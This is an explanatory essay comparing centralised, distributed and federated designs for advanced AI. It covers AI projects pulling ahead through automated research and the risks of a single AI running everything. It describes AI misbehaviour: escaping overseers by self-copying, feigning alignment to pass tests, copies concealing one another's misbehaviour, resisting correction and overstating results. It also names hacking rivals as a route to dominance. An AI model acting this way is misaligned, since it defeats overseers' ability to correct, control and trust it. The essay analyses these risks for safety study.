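# Centralised, distributed and federated designs for advanced AI, and the risks of each

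## What do centralised, distributed and federated mean for advanced AI?

The builders of advanced AI can organise it in at least three ways. A centralised design has one AI system, or many copies run as one, under a single authority. A distributed design has many AI systems with different skills or owners, and no common authority. In a federated design, members keep control over some matters and accept common rules or joint decisions on the rest. The choice of design affects who gains power from the AI and who can stop it if it goes wrong.

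Advanced AI here means systems at or near the level of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work people can do. Definitions of AGI vary slightly. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, a 2025 paper from Google DeepMind, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues require the ability to do any task that humans routinely perform, which, read literally, includes physical work such as plumbing. In *The gathering swarm*, a 2025 post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Gharbawi requires human-level ability across a wide range of tasks. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals people intend.

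Most of these systems are agents, meaning AI systems that plan and act over many steps, using tools. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe the loop inside today's agents. A language model plans the next move, the software around it carries out the move (such as a search or a code edit), the result goes back to the model, and the loop repeats. One specification can run as many instances at once. Each has its own context and behaves as a separate entity, which makes it surprisingly hard to say how many AIs there are.

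### A picture of each design

In a centralised design, a company might train one very capable model and run ten thousand copies of it. Some copies write code, while others plan experiments or check the results. All of them use the same weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how a model responds. A single management team assigns their work and can turn them off.

An example from Tomašev and colleagues helps explain the distributed design. Agent A receives a request for a financial analysis that it cannot produce alone. It asks agent B to search for market news and company filings, agent C to extract the revenue and income figures from the filings, and agent D to run code that looks for trends. Agent A then writes up the result. Suppose a different firm owns each agent, and A's owner pays the other three firms by the job. Nobody can give orders to the whole chain, and any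 firm can raise its price or leave. A large enough network of this kind might amount to what Tomašev and colleagues call patchwork AGI, general ability that no single agent in the network has.

If one firm owned all four agents, the work would go through the same steps, but a manager could rewrite or halt any part of it. So you can't identify the design from the division of labour alone.

In a federated design, five countries might each own data centres and train their own models. They would agree by treaty that no member will start a training run above a certain size until a joint council approves it, and that inspectors from the other members may visit. Each government would still decide what its models do in its own hospitals and tax offices. Companies can make similar arrangements. Reid and colleagues use "federated governance" for the middle of their three tiers, in which organisations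 govern their own agents but agree to one set of rules for a shared environment.

### Three layers that the words run together

People apply these words to different things. *Is Decentralized AI Safer?* (Clifton, Blythman and Tulusan, 2022) uses "decentralized AI" to cover voting on research projects, tamper-proof audit records, markets in personal data and other uses of blockchains (shared ledgers that many computers maintain together). Someone could favour any one of these without being interested in the rest.

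Blockchain developers had already run into confusion over these terms. FEE's *What does decentralization really mean*, a 2017 essay by Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, notes that popular explanations used nearly the same diagram with the labels "decentralized" and "distributed" swapped. Buterin proposed asking separately how many physical computers make up a system, how many people or organisations ultimately control them, and whether the system behaves like a single object or a swarm. By these measures, a blockchain has many computers and no owner, but it behaves like a single object because everyone on it must agree on one ledger.

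The same questions apply to AI, with some adjustment. The first layer is whether one model does the thinking or many do. The second is whether the computing happens at one site or many. The third is authority, meaning the power to set a system's goals, change it and shut it down. One owner may hold that power, many owners may hold it separately, or members may hold it under shared rules.

| Case | How the thinking is divided | Where the computing happens | Who has authority |
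|---|---|---|---|
| One company runs thousands of copies of one model | One model, many copies | One site, or several that the company controls | One owner |
| A market of agents with many owners | Many agents, some of which may share a base model | Many sites, or a few large data centres that many owners rent | Many owners, none with power over the whole |
| One model trained across many sites | One model | Many sites | One company, or many contributors |
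| A treaty project with shared control | Usually one model | One secure site, or sites in several member states | Member states under shared rules |

Training across many sites causes the most confusion. Usually, each site holds a full copy of the model and trains it for a while on its own share of the data. The sites then exchange their changes, combine them, and start again from the same updated copy. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives the example of INTELLECT-1, a model whose contributors' machines worked separately for about 38 minutes and then spent 7 minutes synchronising. However far apart the machines are, they produce a single model with one set of weights.

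The number of sites doesn't settle who is in charge, either. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) sorts training runs by the number of parties and the number of places. xAI's Grok 3 had one party and one place, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had one party and many places, and INTELLECT-1 had many of both. The paper calls the GPT-4.5 arrangement "distributed training", which can mislead, because a model that one company trains across its own data centres belongs to a centralised design. The fourth category, many parties with all the computing in one place, has only a question mark in the paper, but a treaty project with a single secure data centre would fit it.

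Projects that train models with many contributors already exist, and they have grown. *Covenant-72B* (2026) reports a model with 72 billion parameters (individual weights), trained over ordinary internet links by participants who could join and leave freely. *Agora* (2026) describes a smaller run, in which 330 contributor machines, most of them with consumer graphics chips, trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model over 40 days. The two projects differ in what happens to the model after training. Covenant-72B's developers published the weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run a copy and take sole responsibility for it. Agora is designed to keep the model's value within the network of people who contributed to it. A project can therefore spread authority over training without spreading authority over the finished model, or the reverse.

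I would not rely heavily on these examples to understand the most powerful systems. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet had used about a thousand times less computation than frontier models. Their scale was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold at the frontier, which would close the gap in five and a half years if both trends held. Epoch AI thought this fast growth could last another three to six years, but that such projects were unlikely to gather as much computing power as frontier developers this decade. A common rule of thumb (six operations per parameter for each word fragment in the training data) puts Covenant-72B at roughly 5 × 10²³ operations, near the top of Epoch AI's range for such runs in 2025. Where frontier training has been spread across many sites, those sites have mostly had a single owner.

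The market of agents, by contrast, can look more distributed than it is. A thousand firms may each own an agent, but every agent may be a copy of the same base model, a possibility that Tomašev and colleagues raise themselves. If the firms also rent the model from its developer, it runs in the developer's data centres, and the developer can change or withdraw it for all of them at once. The internet developed in a similar way. Its basic protocol treats every machine as both a sender and a receiver, but *Decentralisation in the blockchain space* recounts how highly centralised networks for commerce and communication grew on top of it. The paper also observes that people who try to decentralise the upper layers often assume that this will decentralise power too.

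The layers sometimes affect one another. FEE's essay acknowledges that putting the computers in one place often leads to putting control in one place. It offers parliaments as an exception, where the members all meet in one chamber but the people who maintain it gain no real say over the votes. A treaty project's data centre is a harder case, because the host state could seize the machines, and with them the model.

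### Federated learning and federated authority

In machine learning, "federated" refers to a way of training a shared model on data that different parties hold, classically without collecting the data in one place. This technical meaning has little to do with who is in charge. *A Survey on Decentralized Federated Learning* (2023) describes the standard round of federated learning. A central server sends the current model to a selection of participants, which might be phones or hospitals. Each participant trains the model on its own data and sends back the updated version. The server combines the updates and begins again. In one variant, there is no server and neighbouring participants swap updates directly.

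Three American nuclear-weapons laboratories (Sandia, Lawrence Livermore and Los Alamos) have used the standard form of federated training. *From Pilots to Production* (Kotevska, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) reports that a central server coordinated the training while restricted data stayed at the laboratory that held it, and that the laboratories went on to train models on proprietary data in this way. In a related project across four US government supercomputers, each with a different slice of a chemistry dataset, the joint model outperformed every model that a single site had trained alone. But the three weapons laboratories all belong to one federal agency, the National Nuclear Security Administration, so their data was ultimately under one authority.

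Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, define federated learning as clients collaborating under a service provider's coordination while keeping full control over their data and over which programs may use it. For example, someone who uses Google's phone keyboard can opt out of training its model, but the definition doesn't require that they have any say in what the finished model is for or whether Google replaces it.

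Some federated systems now move the training data, so the usual shorthand that the data never moves is out of date for them. In the keyboard system that Daly and colleagues built, phones upload encrypted training data to Google's servers, where training happens inside protected hardware that can decrypt the data only for programs listed in a public log. Privacy now depends on the rules about which programs can read the data rather than on where the data is.

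Federated authority means that members have votes, vetoes and the right to leave. A treaty project could have federated authority and still keep all its chips and files in one building. Training software cannot provide these rights. Kotevska and colleagues found that even technical federations fail most often from a lack of coordination among people and institutions, and that slow contracting delayed commercial federations more than any shortage of computing power.

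### Singletons and multipolar worlds

So far we have applied these terms to a single project or market, but a world can contain several designs at once. Five rival companies that each run a centralised system make up a multipolar world, in which several AIs or AI-equipped powers have roughly comparable strength.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "singleton", which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". This agency could prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and exert effective control over major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

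Whether something is a singleton depends on the reach of its authority, not the number of models inside it. A superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart would qualify, and so would a world dictatorship or a democratic world republic. Bostrom even counts a moral code, if everyone came to follow it and it were strict enough to coordinate behaviour across the whole of society. A singleton can also contain a huge variety of independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal state does. A treaty council that could enforce its decisions on every country would count, however many AIs its members ran, but a company with the world's best AI and one strong rival would not.

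Early AI safety work mostly considered a single system. According to Tomašev and colleagues, most current methods do too, including training on human judgements of a model's answers and reading its written reasoning for signs of trouble. One exception they credit is Eric Drexler, who argued in 2019 that superintelligent abilities were more likely to come from many coordinated services than from one monolithic agent. As late as 2025, Gharbawi wrote that most discussions of AGI implicitly assumed a single, centralised entity. Attention has since begun to shift. The 2026 study by Reid and colleagues deals entirely with failures that arise between agents, many of which would not show up in any test of a single agent.

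### Two kinds of breakout, and the endpoint

Breakout is the point at which one AI or project gets so far ahead, or so far out of control, that others may be unable to stop it. These two events call for rather different precautions.

One way advanced AI could become centralised is for a single project to outrun its rivals. The AI may do exactly what its owners ask, which is a problem for everyone else. Bostrom describes how an agency with a decisive technological lead could use that lead to stop others from catching up.

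The other is an AI escaping its overseers, for example by copying itself onto machines they don't control. This doesn't require a lead over other projects, at least at the start, and it can involve more than one AI. Reid and colleagues' concerns include populations of agents that replicate and capture shared infrastructure.

Better alignment makes an AI less likely to escape. It does nothing by itself to stop a project from getting ahead of its rivals, and might make that problem worse, since a reliably obedient system is more useful to an owner who wants to dominate. Both can happen at once if the leading project loses control of its AI and no rival is strong enough to contain it.

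A breakout is an event, while the endpoint is the lasting arrangement of AI systems and authority that follows the transition to very powerful AI. The same breakout could lead to different endpoints. A company that outran its rivals might rule alone, its government might take it over, or it might hand control to a body that many countries share. A singleton could also form without a breakout. Bostrom thought that support for one could build gradually if the world kept failing to solve problems such as arms races, and that a catastrophe might speed the process, as the two world wars did for the League of Nations and the United Nations.

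## How could one AI project pull ahead of all the others?

For one project to pull far ahead of the others, AI first has to take over enough AI research to speed it up. The project with the best AI then has to improve faster than its rivals for long enough that a small lead becomes a large one. Finally, before anyone catches up, it has to turn that lead into a decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to allow complete domination of the world. The project could then act as a world government, even if no one had chosen it to.

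AI companies already use their own models to do a good deal of their research. AISI's *Technical primer*, a November 2026 guide from the British government's AI Security Institute, calls this "AI R&D automation" and calls the full version, in which no human needs to intervene, "recursive self-improvement". Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* similarly defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote that it hadn't achieved this and that doing so wasn't inevitable.

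Research is likely to speed up because AI labour can grow much faster than human labour. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the world's human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. AI research effort was on course to grow about 25-fold a year, because companies' computing power for running models was growing 2.5-fold a year and the cost of running a model of a given ability was falling tenfold. At that rate, a year after AI effort matched human effort, the combined total would be about 13 times as large.

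Using AI models to do research helps every project with good models and enough chips, but the leader gets the help first. Suppose company A's models can run a research project unaided from January, and company B's can't until May. For those four months, only A has thousands of extra researchers.

### The lead and the doubling time

The value of a four-month lead depends on how fast AI capability is growing. A lead can turn into dominance only if capability's doubling time is much shorter than the lead.

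If two projects are on the same exponential curve, with capability doubling every d months and the follower L months behind, the leader is 2^(L/d) times as capable. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, provides a rough value for d. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the length of task AI can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a four-month lead makes the leader about 2.2 times as capable. If capability doubled every two weeks, the same lead would span nearly nine doublings and make the leader about 400 times as capable.

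| Lead | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 1.8 months | Doubling every two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 4 months | 2.2 | 4.7 | about 400 |
| 12 months | 10 | about 100 | about 70 million |

(Nobody should take the 70 million literally. A project would run out of chips, power or ideas long before its 26th doubling in a year.)

Two projects on the same exponential curve keep the same capability ratio for as long as the curve lasts, so a leader that is 2.2 times as capable today will still be 2.2 times as capable in five years. The leader can pull far ahead only if its progress speeds up before the follower's does. If the leader's doubling time suddenly drops from 3.6 months to two weeks, and the follower's does the same four months later, the ratio rises from 2.2 to about 30 after two months and about 400 after four, then stops growing.

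A lasting difference in pace would also let one project pull ahead. A leader that improves twice as fast as its rival adds a month to its lead every month, so a four-month lead becomes a 16-month lead after a year.

### What the formula leaves out

Good ideas get harder to find, and a fairly small change in how quickly this happens decides whether a lead grows rapidly or fades. Suppose each doubling of capability makes research twice as fast, but the next doubling takes 1.5 times as much research as the last. Each doubling then takes three-quarters as long as the one before (3.6 months, 2.7, 2.0 and so on). Infinitely many doublings would fit into 14.4 months, so some physical limit would have to stop them. By its eighth doubling, the leader would be roughly 25 times as capable as a follower four months behind. But if the next doubling takes three times as much research, each one takes 1.5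 times as long as the last (3.6 months, 5.4, 8.1). The leader slows down first, and by its third doubling it is only about 1.4 times as capable as a follower four months behind.

Training also takes time. If each new generation needs three months of training, a four-month lead leaves time for only one, which would have to deliver almost nine doublings to put the leader 400 times ahead. Developers can improve the software around a model more quickly, without retraining it, but it's unclear how much they would gain from that.

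A project with more chips can also beat the one with the best algorithms, because progress depends on chips and power too. Anthropic names chip production, grid expansion and the bandwidth between chips as possible limits on progress. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimated in March 2025 that the biggest training runs could grow about 10,000-fold before hitting power and other limits, so these may not hold back progress soon.

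Copying helps followers catch up. Anyone who steals the leader's weights immediately has the same model, although they still need chips to run it. Rivals can also learn from published papers, former employees and the answers of any model on sale. They can pay to use the leader's latest public model for their own research, unless the leader stops selling it.

The formula also treats capability as a quantity. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) points out that AI has no scale on which one more unit always means the same amount of improvement, the way one more degree Celsius always means the same rise in temperature. On METR's measure, "2.2 times as capable" means that the leader's AI can complete tasks about twice as long as a rival's AI can. That could be a minor convenience, or just enough to find the one flaw in a rival's security.

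Even a large lead in capability does not by itself give an AI project power over others. The United States had the world's only atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 and did not stop the Soviet Union from building one. An AI project would need some way to disable its rivals. It might break into their computers and sabotage their training runs, buy up the chips they need, or persuade a government to shut them down. A break-in could take days, but cornering a market or winning an election usually takes years, which is too long for a project with a four-month lead.

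In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) doubts that automated AI research would produce the necessary capabilities. Reed argues that models get good at what they can practise, and that for most tasks AI companies have plenty of text about the task but no record of anyone doing it. For example, Reed is fairly confident that no AI company has data showing which of several drone designs would most help Ukraine's war effort. If a project kept its AI inside a data centre, the AI's test scores would therefore rise while its abilities in the outside world lagged behind.

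But Reed makes an exception for programming, where the work itself consists of text, and breaking into a rival's computers is largely a programming task. Anthropic reports that its Mythos Preview model found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important software in the first weeks of Project Glasswing. Defenders can use such models too, but Reed's argument does least to rule out hacking rivals as a route to dominance.

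### How much AI research does AI do?

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In November, a second OpenAI report, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), reported that in October, agents working without help completed about 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them, up from 23% in March.

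In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed about 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models. This unevenness limits how much AI can speed up research overall. If AI did 46% of all research work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go about 1.9 times as fast. For a tenfold speed-up, AI would have to do 90% of the work instantly.

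AI does best when someone has already fixed the goal and can score the result. Anthropic gives each new Claude model the code for training a small AI and asks it to make the code run faster. The average speed-up rose from about threefold in May 2025 to about 52-fold by April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. In another Anthropic project, Claude agents looked for ways to let a weak model supervise a stronger one. The agents closed 97% of the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's best, while two human researchers closed 23% in about a week. However, people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

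In a harder test, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a new training method. Each had 3,000 hours of graphics chip time and no internet access. Epoch compared their results with a recent human method that neither had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for its slower training, apparently by reusing older techniques. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and both overstated their results in their write-ups, so people had to check everything.

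The test covered only one invention, and Owen and Bye note that recent models did far better than models from a year earlier would have. Two newer models still failed to fully match the human method, even though their training data probably included it. This suggests a weakness in carrying out ideas as well as in having them.

METR found a similar weakness in judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful. There are signs that judgement is improving too. Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had gone down a wrong path, and asked its models what they would have done next. Its best model beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026. Choosing moments when the researcher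 had gone wrong favours the model, but equally at both dates.

METR's 3.6-month doubling time reflects progress from every source, including larger training runs and human ideas, so it isn't a measure of self-improvement. It comes mostly from software tasks and is only a stand-in for capability, but it is fairly stable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data with more uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Changes of that size would put the ratio for a four-month lead between about 2.0 and 2.4.

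However, the proxy may overstate AI's abilities in other areas. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI capabilities was mostly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. In January 2026, METR acknowledged that it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest.

### The case for a runaway lead

The best evidence that the feedback loop has started comes from inside Anthropic. The company gave METR unusually deep access for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the speed-up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times, and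 adds that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

A doubling of the overall pace implies a much bigger increase in research labour, which Cotra (2026) estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress also comes from larger training runs, so for the overall pace to double, algorithms must have been improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Improving algorithms takes both labour and chips to test ideas. If the two matter equally, and the supply of chips hasn't sped up, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times. Cotra then allows for the easy ideas running out and arrives at about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally put their own gain at about 12 times.

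The same square rule gives a rough idea of what a runaway would take. Cutting the doubling time from 3.6 months to two weeks is nearly an eightfold speed-up, which would need about 60 times as much research labour. At the 25-fold annual growth estimated in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, that would take about 15 months. Ideas would get harder to find in the meantime, so it would probably take longer. On the other hand, the 25-fold estimate counts only more AI researchers, not smarter ones.

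According to Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, progress at Anthropic doubled when labour sped up, even though chip growth did not. Davidson argues that this rules out the strong form of a popular objection from some economists, that a shortage of chips for experiments would cancel out almost any gain in labour.

A lead may also be longer than it looks, because the leading developers have stronger models that they haven't released. If a company uses a model internally for three months before selling it, a rival that seems six months behind may be nine months behind, which raises the ratio from 3.2 to 5.7 at METR's doubling time. The gap would be smaller if the rival also had unreleased models.

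### The case for a close race

METR compared Anthropic with its own past, not with its competitors. If OpenAI and Google have sped up by a similar amount, the lead in months stays the same. OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on research tasks between March and October, so Anthropic is clearly not the only company getting more help from its AI.

The gaps that outsiders can see are modest. In December 2026, the best open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) came from Chinese companies and were some months behind the best models on sale. A six-month gap gives the ratio of 3.2. A lead of that size is a serious commercial advantage, but it's hard to see how a project could use it to conquer the world.

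OpenAI and Google also look close to each other. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared forecasts based on METR's trend with the companies' records of how AI performs in their own work. The forecasts implied that at the start of September the best AI could complete 26.7-hour tasks with 80% reliability. Naam's ratios imply that the real figure was about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly from June to October than forecast.

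Naam's comparison has weaknesses. Some of the tasks that staff give an AI may be impossible for anyone, which would lower the reliability figure. Anthropic hasn't released comparable data and could be well ahead of both companies. The comparison is still a good reason not to treat METR's doubling time as the speed at which a research organisation is automating itself.

Shortages could still slow progress later. In Davidson's account of the feedback loop, better AI provides more research labour, more labour adds to total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. He now thinks the first link is much stronger than he previously believed, but he still finds it plausible that a shortage of chips for experiments will weaken the second. Some algorithms may also show their value only in larger training runs, which more labour can't supply. Davidson expects AI research to be fully automated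 sooner than he did before, but thinks that whether progress would then keep accelerating "still could go either way".

Both cases fit what outsiders can see in late 2026. Known leads and METR's doubling time give ratios in the single digits, well short of a decisive advantage unless a small edge makes a decisive attack possible. For a runaway, one project would have to become several times faster and keep its methods secret for months. Outsiders might not notice until late. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. Hiding that information protects the company's lead but also makes it harder for rivals and governments to tell how large the lead is.

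## What can go wrong if a single AI runs everything?

A single AI could end up in charge because its project got ahead of every rival, or because governments agreed to put it in charge. Either way, the result would be a singleton with a centralised AI at the top. Bostrom has written about singletons since 2002, and his work contains both a strong case for having one and some of the main reasons to fear it.

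### The case for one system

Some problems persist because nobody has authority over everyone involved. Two countries might both prefer a world without swarms of killer drones, but if each fears that the other will build them, both will build them. An authority above them could ban the drones and send inspectors. Bostrom puts arms races first among the problems that a singleton could solve. He also worries about a race to colonise space. In a model by the economist Robin Hanson, the competitors in such a race would burn up the resources they all wanted. A singleton set up before a breakthrough such as superintelligence could also share out the gains, which might otherwise all go to whoever made the breakthrough.

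Bostrom's last worry is evolution, which he sees no firm reason to trust. For example, AIs that use all their resources to copy themselves might come to vastly outnumber AIs that use some of theirs to help people. A singleton could change the rules so that reckless copying no longer gave AIs an advantage.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom gives a more urgent reason. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn that cannot be put back. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. One of his examples is a world where anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass destruction whatever the penalty. In a world of eight billion, that is more than 8,000 people. He estimates that halving their number might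 cut the risk from such technologies by only 5% or 10%, because those who remained could still do enough damage.

To survive, states would have to catch nearly all of these people in advance. Bostrom sketches a system in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI interprets the recordings as they come in, and human officers look into anything suspicious. He calculated that it would cost $140 per person per year, or less than 1% of world GDP.

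Bostrom argues that the world would need an institution that could impose its decisions on states, because policing inside countries wouldn't stop governments from using a weapon that rewarded whoever struck first. The institution might have to exist before the danger was obvious, since a black ball could leave only hours or days to respond. Even decades of warning may not be enough. Both superpowers knew throughout the Cold War that nuclear weapons might destroy them, yet they managed only limited disarmament.

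In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom adds that coordination may matter more than intelligence. Katja Grace's reading guide, *Superintelligence 8*, explains his idea of a "wise singleton", which is patient, careful about risks to humanity's whole future, and free of opponents. Bostrom thinks a wise singleton with no more than present human intelligence could eventually take over much of the reachable universe. On this view, humanity's main limitation is its inability to act together.

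None of this shows that the world should put an AI in charge. Bostrom leaves open whether the urn contains a black ball and whether the benefits of strong global governance outweigh the dangers. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too heavily on governance. A treaty body with strong powers of inspection could also provide much of the same protection without an AI in charge. The transition to a single AI could itself be violent. Zweibelson (2023), a strategist at US Space Command, describes a "singleton paradox" in which an AI singleton might end war or might set off a catastrophic war between those who have one and those still trying to build one.

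### Only one try at alignment

A misaligned AI that ran the world could stop anyone from correcting or replacing it, whereas a company whose chatbot behaves badly can withdraw it, retrain it and release a better version.

An AI that ran everything wouldn't have good goals just because it was intelligent. Bostrom argues that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, which he calls the orthogonality thesis. He also thinks an AI might use a decisive advantage that people would hesitate to use. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* illustrates this with a bet. Few people would stake everything they own on a 50–50 chance of doubling it, because losing everything would hurt more than doubling it would help. But an AI that wanted as many solar panels as possible would value the second billion panels as much as the first, so it would accept the bet at any odds better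 than even.

Testing might not reveal that the AI is misaligned. *Superintelligence 8* summarises a takeover scenario in which the AI improves itself, then pretends to be nice while it prepares, and acts openly only at the end. Suppose developers believe there is a 10% chance that their system is misaligned, and they have a test that every aligned system passes and 90% of misaligned systems fail. If their system passes, the chance that it is misaligned falls to about 1%. But if misaligned systems can recognise the test and pass it 95% of the time, a pass lowers the chance only to about 9.5%.

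In the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a failure to control superintelligence could kill everyone. Reviewing the book, Adler contrasts this with spaceflight, where a failed landing sets engineers back a few years and hundreds of millions of dollars, but they can try again.

Developers get many tries with weaker systems. They found most of today's alignment methods by trial and error, on models that couldn't do too much harm when a method failed. People disagree about whether those lessons will carry over to the first system that can resist correction. A weaker model's good behaviour is ambiguous evidence, because the model may be unable to get away with behaving badly.

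Developers may also not know when they have reached that system. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, Saunders expects AI companies to face a series of risky decisions as their models improve, "each time rolling the dice" on whether the latest one is dangerous. He thinks even a 1 in 1,000 chance of doom is probably too high. If each of ten decisions carried a 2% chance, the overall chance would be about 18%.

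The computer scientist Ernest Davis doubts that greater intelligence would bring as much power as Bostrom expects. Bostrom thinks a superintelligence would have roughly the power over people that people have over mice. Davis asks whether an elephant and a mouse might be the better comparison, since an elephant's much larger brain doesn't put it in command of mice. If he is right, people could probably switch off a misaligned AI that still had to gain power for itself, but they would find it harder if they had already given it control of the electricity grid and the police.

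### An obedient AI with the wrong masters

A single AI can also do harm if alignment works and it does exactly what its controllers intend. If they tell it to find and jail their critics, it will do so efficiently. To the critics, this might look just like a misaligned AI that had turned on them, but it needs a different remedy. The people who can switch the AI off would have every reason to do so if it were misaligned, but in this case they gave the order.

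Well-meaning masters can also be wrong. They might tell the AI to plant the same high-yield wheat in every country, without realising how vulnerable it is to a new fungus. A good AI adviser would warn them. If they didn't listen, a strictly obedient AI would plant the wheat anyway.

Developers could build an AI that refuses sufficiently bad orders. But if it were wrong about which orders are bad, it might refuse to let anyone correct it, so developers would again have only one try at getting it right. One compromise is an AI that can refuse to act but never resists shutdown or retraining. Such an AI could refuse to jail the critics for a while, but determined rulers could keep retraining it until it agreed.

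### One error, everywhere

Even a well-aligned AI controlled by sensible people would make mistakes. Bostrom points out that states can also go bad, but if a singleton goes bad, the whole civilisation does too.

If 100 regions each had their own AI, with an independent 1% chance every year of a ruinous mistake, an average of one region a year would be ruined, and the other 99 could help it recover. If a single AI ran all 100 regions with the same 1% chance, the average would still be one region a year, but only because each year there would be a 1% chance of all 100 collapsing together. The chance of that happening at least once in a century is about 63%. A single AI could still be the better choice if it were much more reliable. Its chance of a ruinous mistake would have to be 1 in 10,000 a year, a hundred times lower, to bring the risk over a century down to about 1%.

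A centralised AI would probably run as thousands of copies. Whether they count as a single point of failure depends on what goes wrong.

| What goes wrong | Do more copies help? |
|---|---|
| A data centre loses power | Yes, copies elsewhere can carry on |
| One copy makes a random slip | Usually, because other copies can catch it |
| Training leaves a blind spot | Very little, because every copy has it |
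| An attacker finds a message that tricks the model | Very little, because the same message will probably trick other copies |
| The model has the wrong goals | No, and copies that check one another may hide one another's misbehaviour |
| The owner gives a terrible order | No, because every copy has the same owner |

Giving copies different instructions can make them somewhat more independent. For example, a copy told to look for flaws may find some that the copy doing the work missed. But all the copies have the same training and the same owner, so for the worst failures in the table, even ten thousand copies are a single point of failure.

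More copies also create more work for the people overseeing them. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, uses the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's phrase "hive mind" for AIs that do research and could outnumber and outpace their human overseers. If these AIs made development 30 times as fast, people might have to do at least 30 times as much checking.

### Nobody outside to notice or object

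Bostrom lists several ways in which other countries can limit the damage when one country is badly run. They may overtake it economically or intervene by force. Some of its people may emigrate, foreign technology may trickle in, and the example of more successful societies may inspire reform. Around three million people left East Germany for the West before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, which clearly showed, even without official statistics, which system they preferred.

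If a single AI ran the whole world, people could not move to a place run differently or compare its results with those of another system. If the economy grew by 1% a year, nobody could be sure whether another approach would have produced 3%. Bostrom warns that a world government committed to a bad ideology might never allow the experiments that could reveal a better way. The AI might also produce most of the evidence about its own performance, such as crime figures and hospital records, so its overseers would be checking its work against its own reports.

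Even people who noticed a problem would need the power to fix it. A surveillance system that can find people secretly making bombs can also find those secretly working for reform. Bostrom acknowledges that such a system could help despots prevent rebellion, and that people who know they are always being recorded may stop saying anything unusual.

Bostrom suggests that a good singleton could deliberately maintain a variety of societies within it. If 20 regions ran their schools differently, for example, people could again compare the results and see which approach worked best. However, the regions couldn't force the AI to change course, and they would keep their independence only for as long as the AI allowed it.

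Without outside pressure, the values of the AI, or of the people who control it, could last indefinitely. Dictatorships often weaken when the dictator dies or soldiers refuse to fire on a crowd. An AI needn't age, could pass exact copies of its goals to its successors, and could replace the soldiers with machines. Bostrom thought a singleton might become permanently stable if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it prevent every internal challenge.

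A single AI running everything would be unsafe even if its builders had good intentions. If European governments had built one in 1700 and aligned it perfectly with their own values, it might still be enforcing slavery today. A procedure for amending the AI's values would help, but if it were easy to use, a bad ruler could rewrite them, and if it were hard, old mistakes would survive. Constitutions have the same problem, but people can at least replace a constitution after a revolution.

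### An AI that only prevents catastrophes

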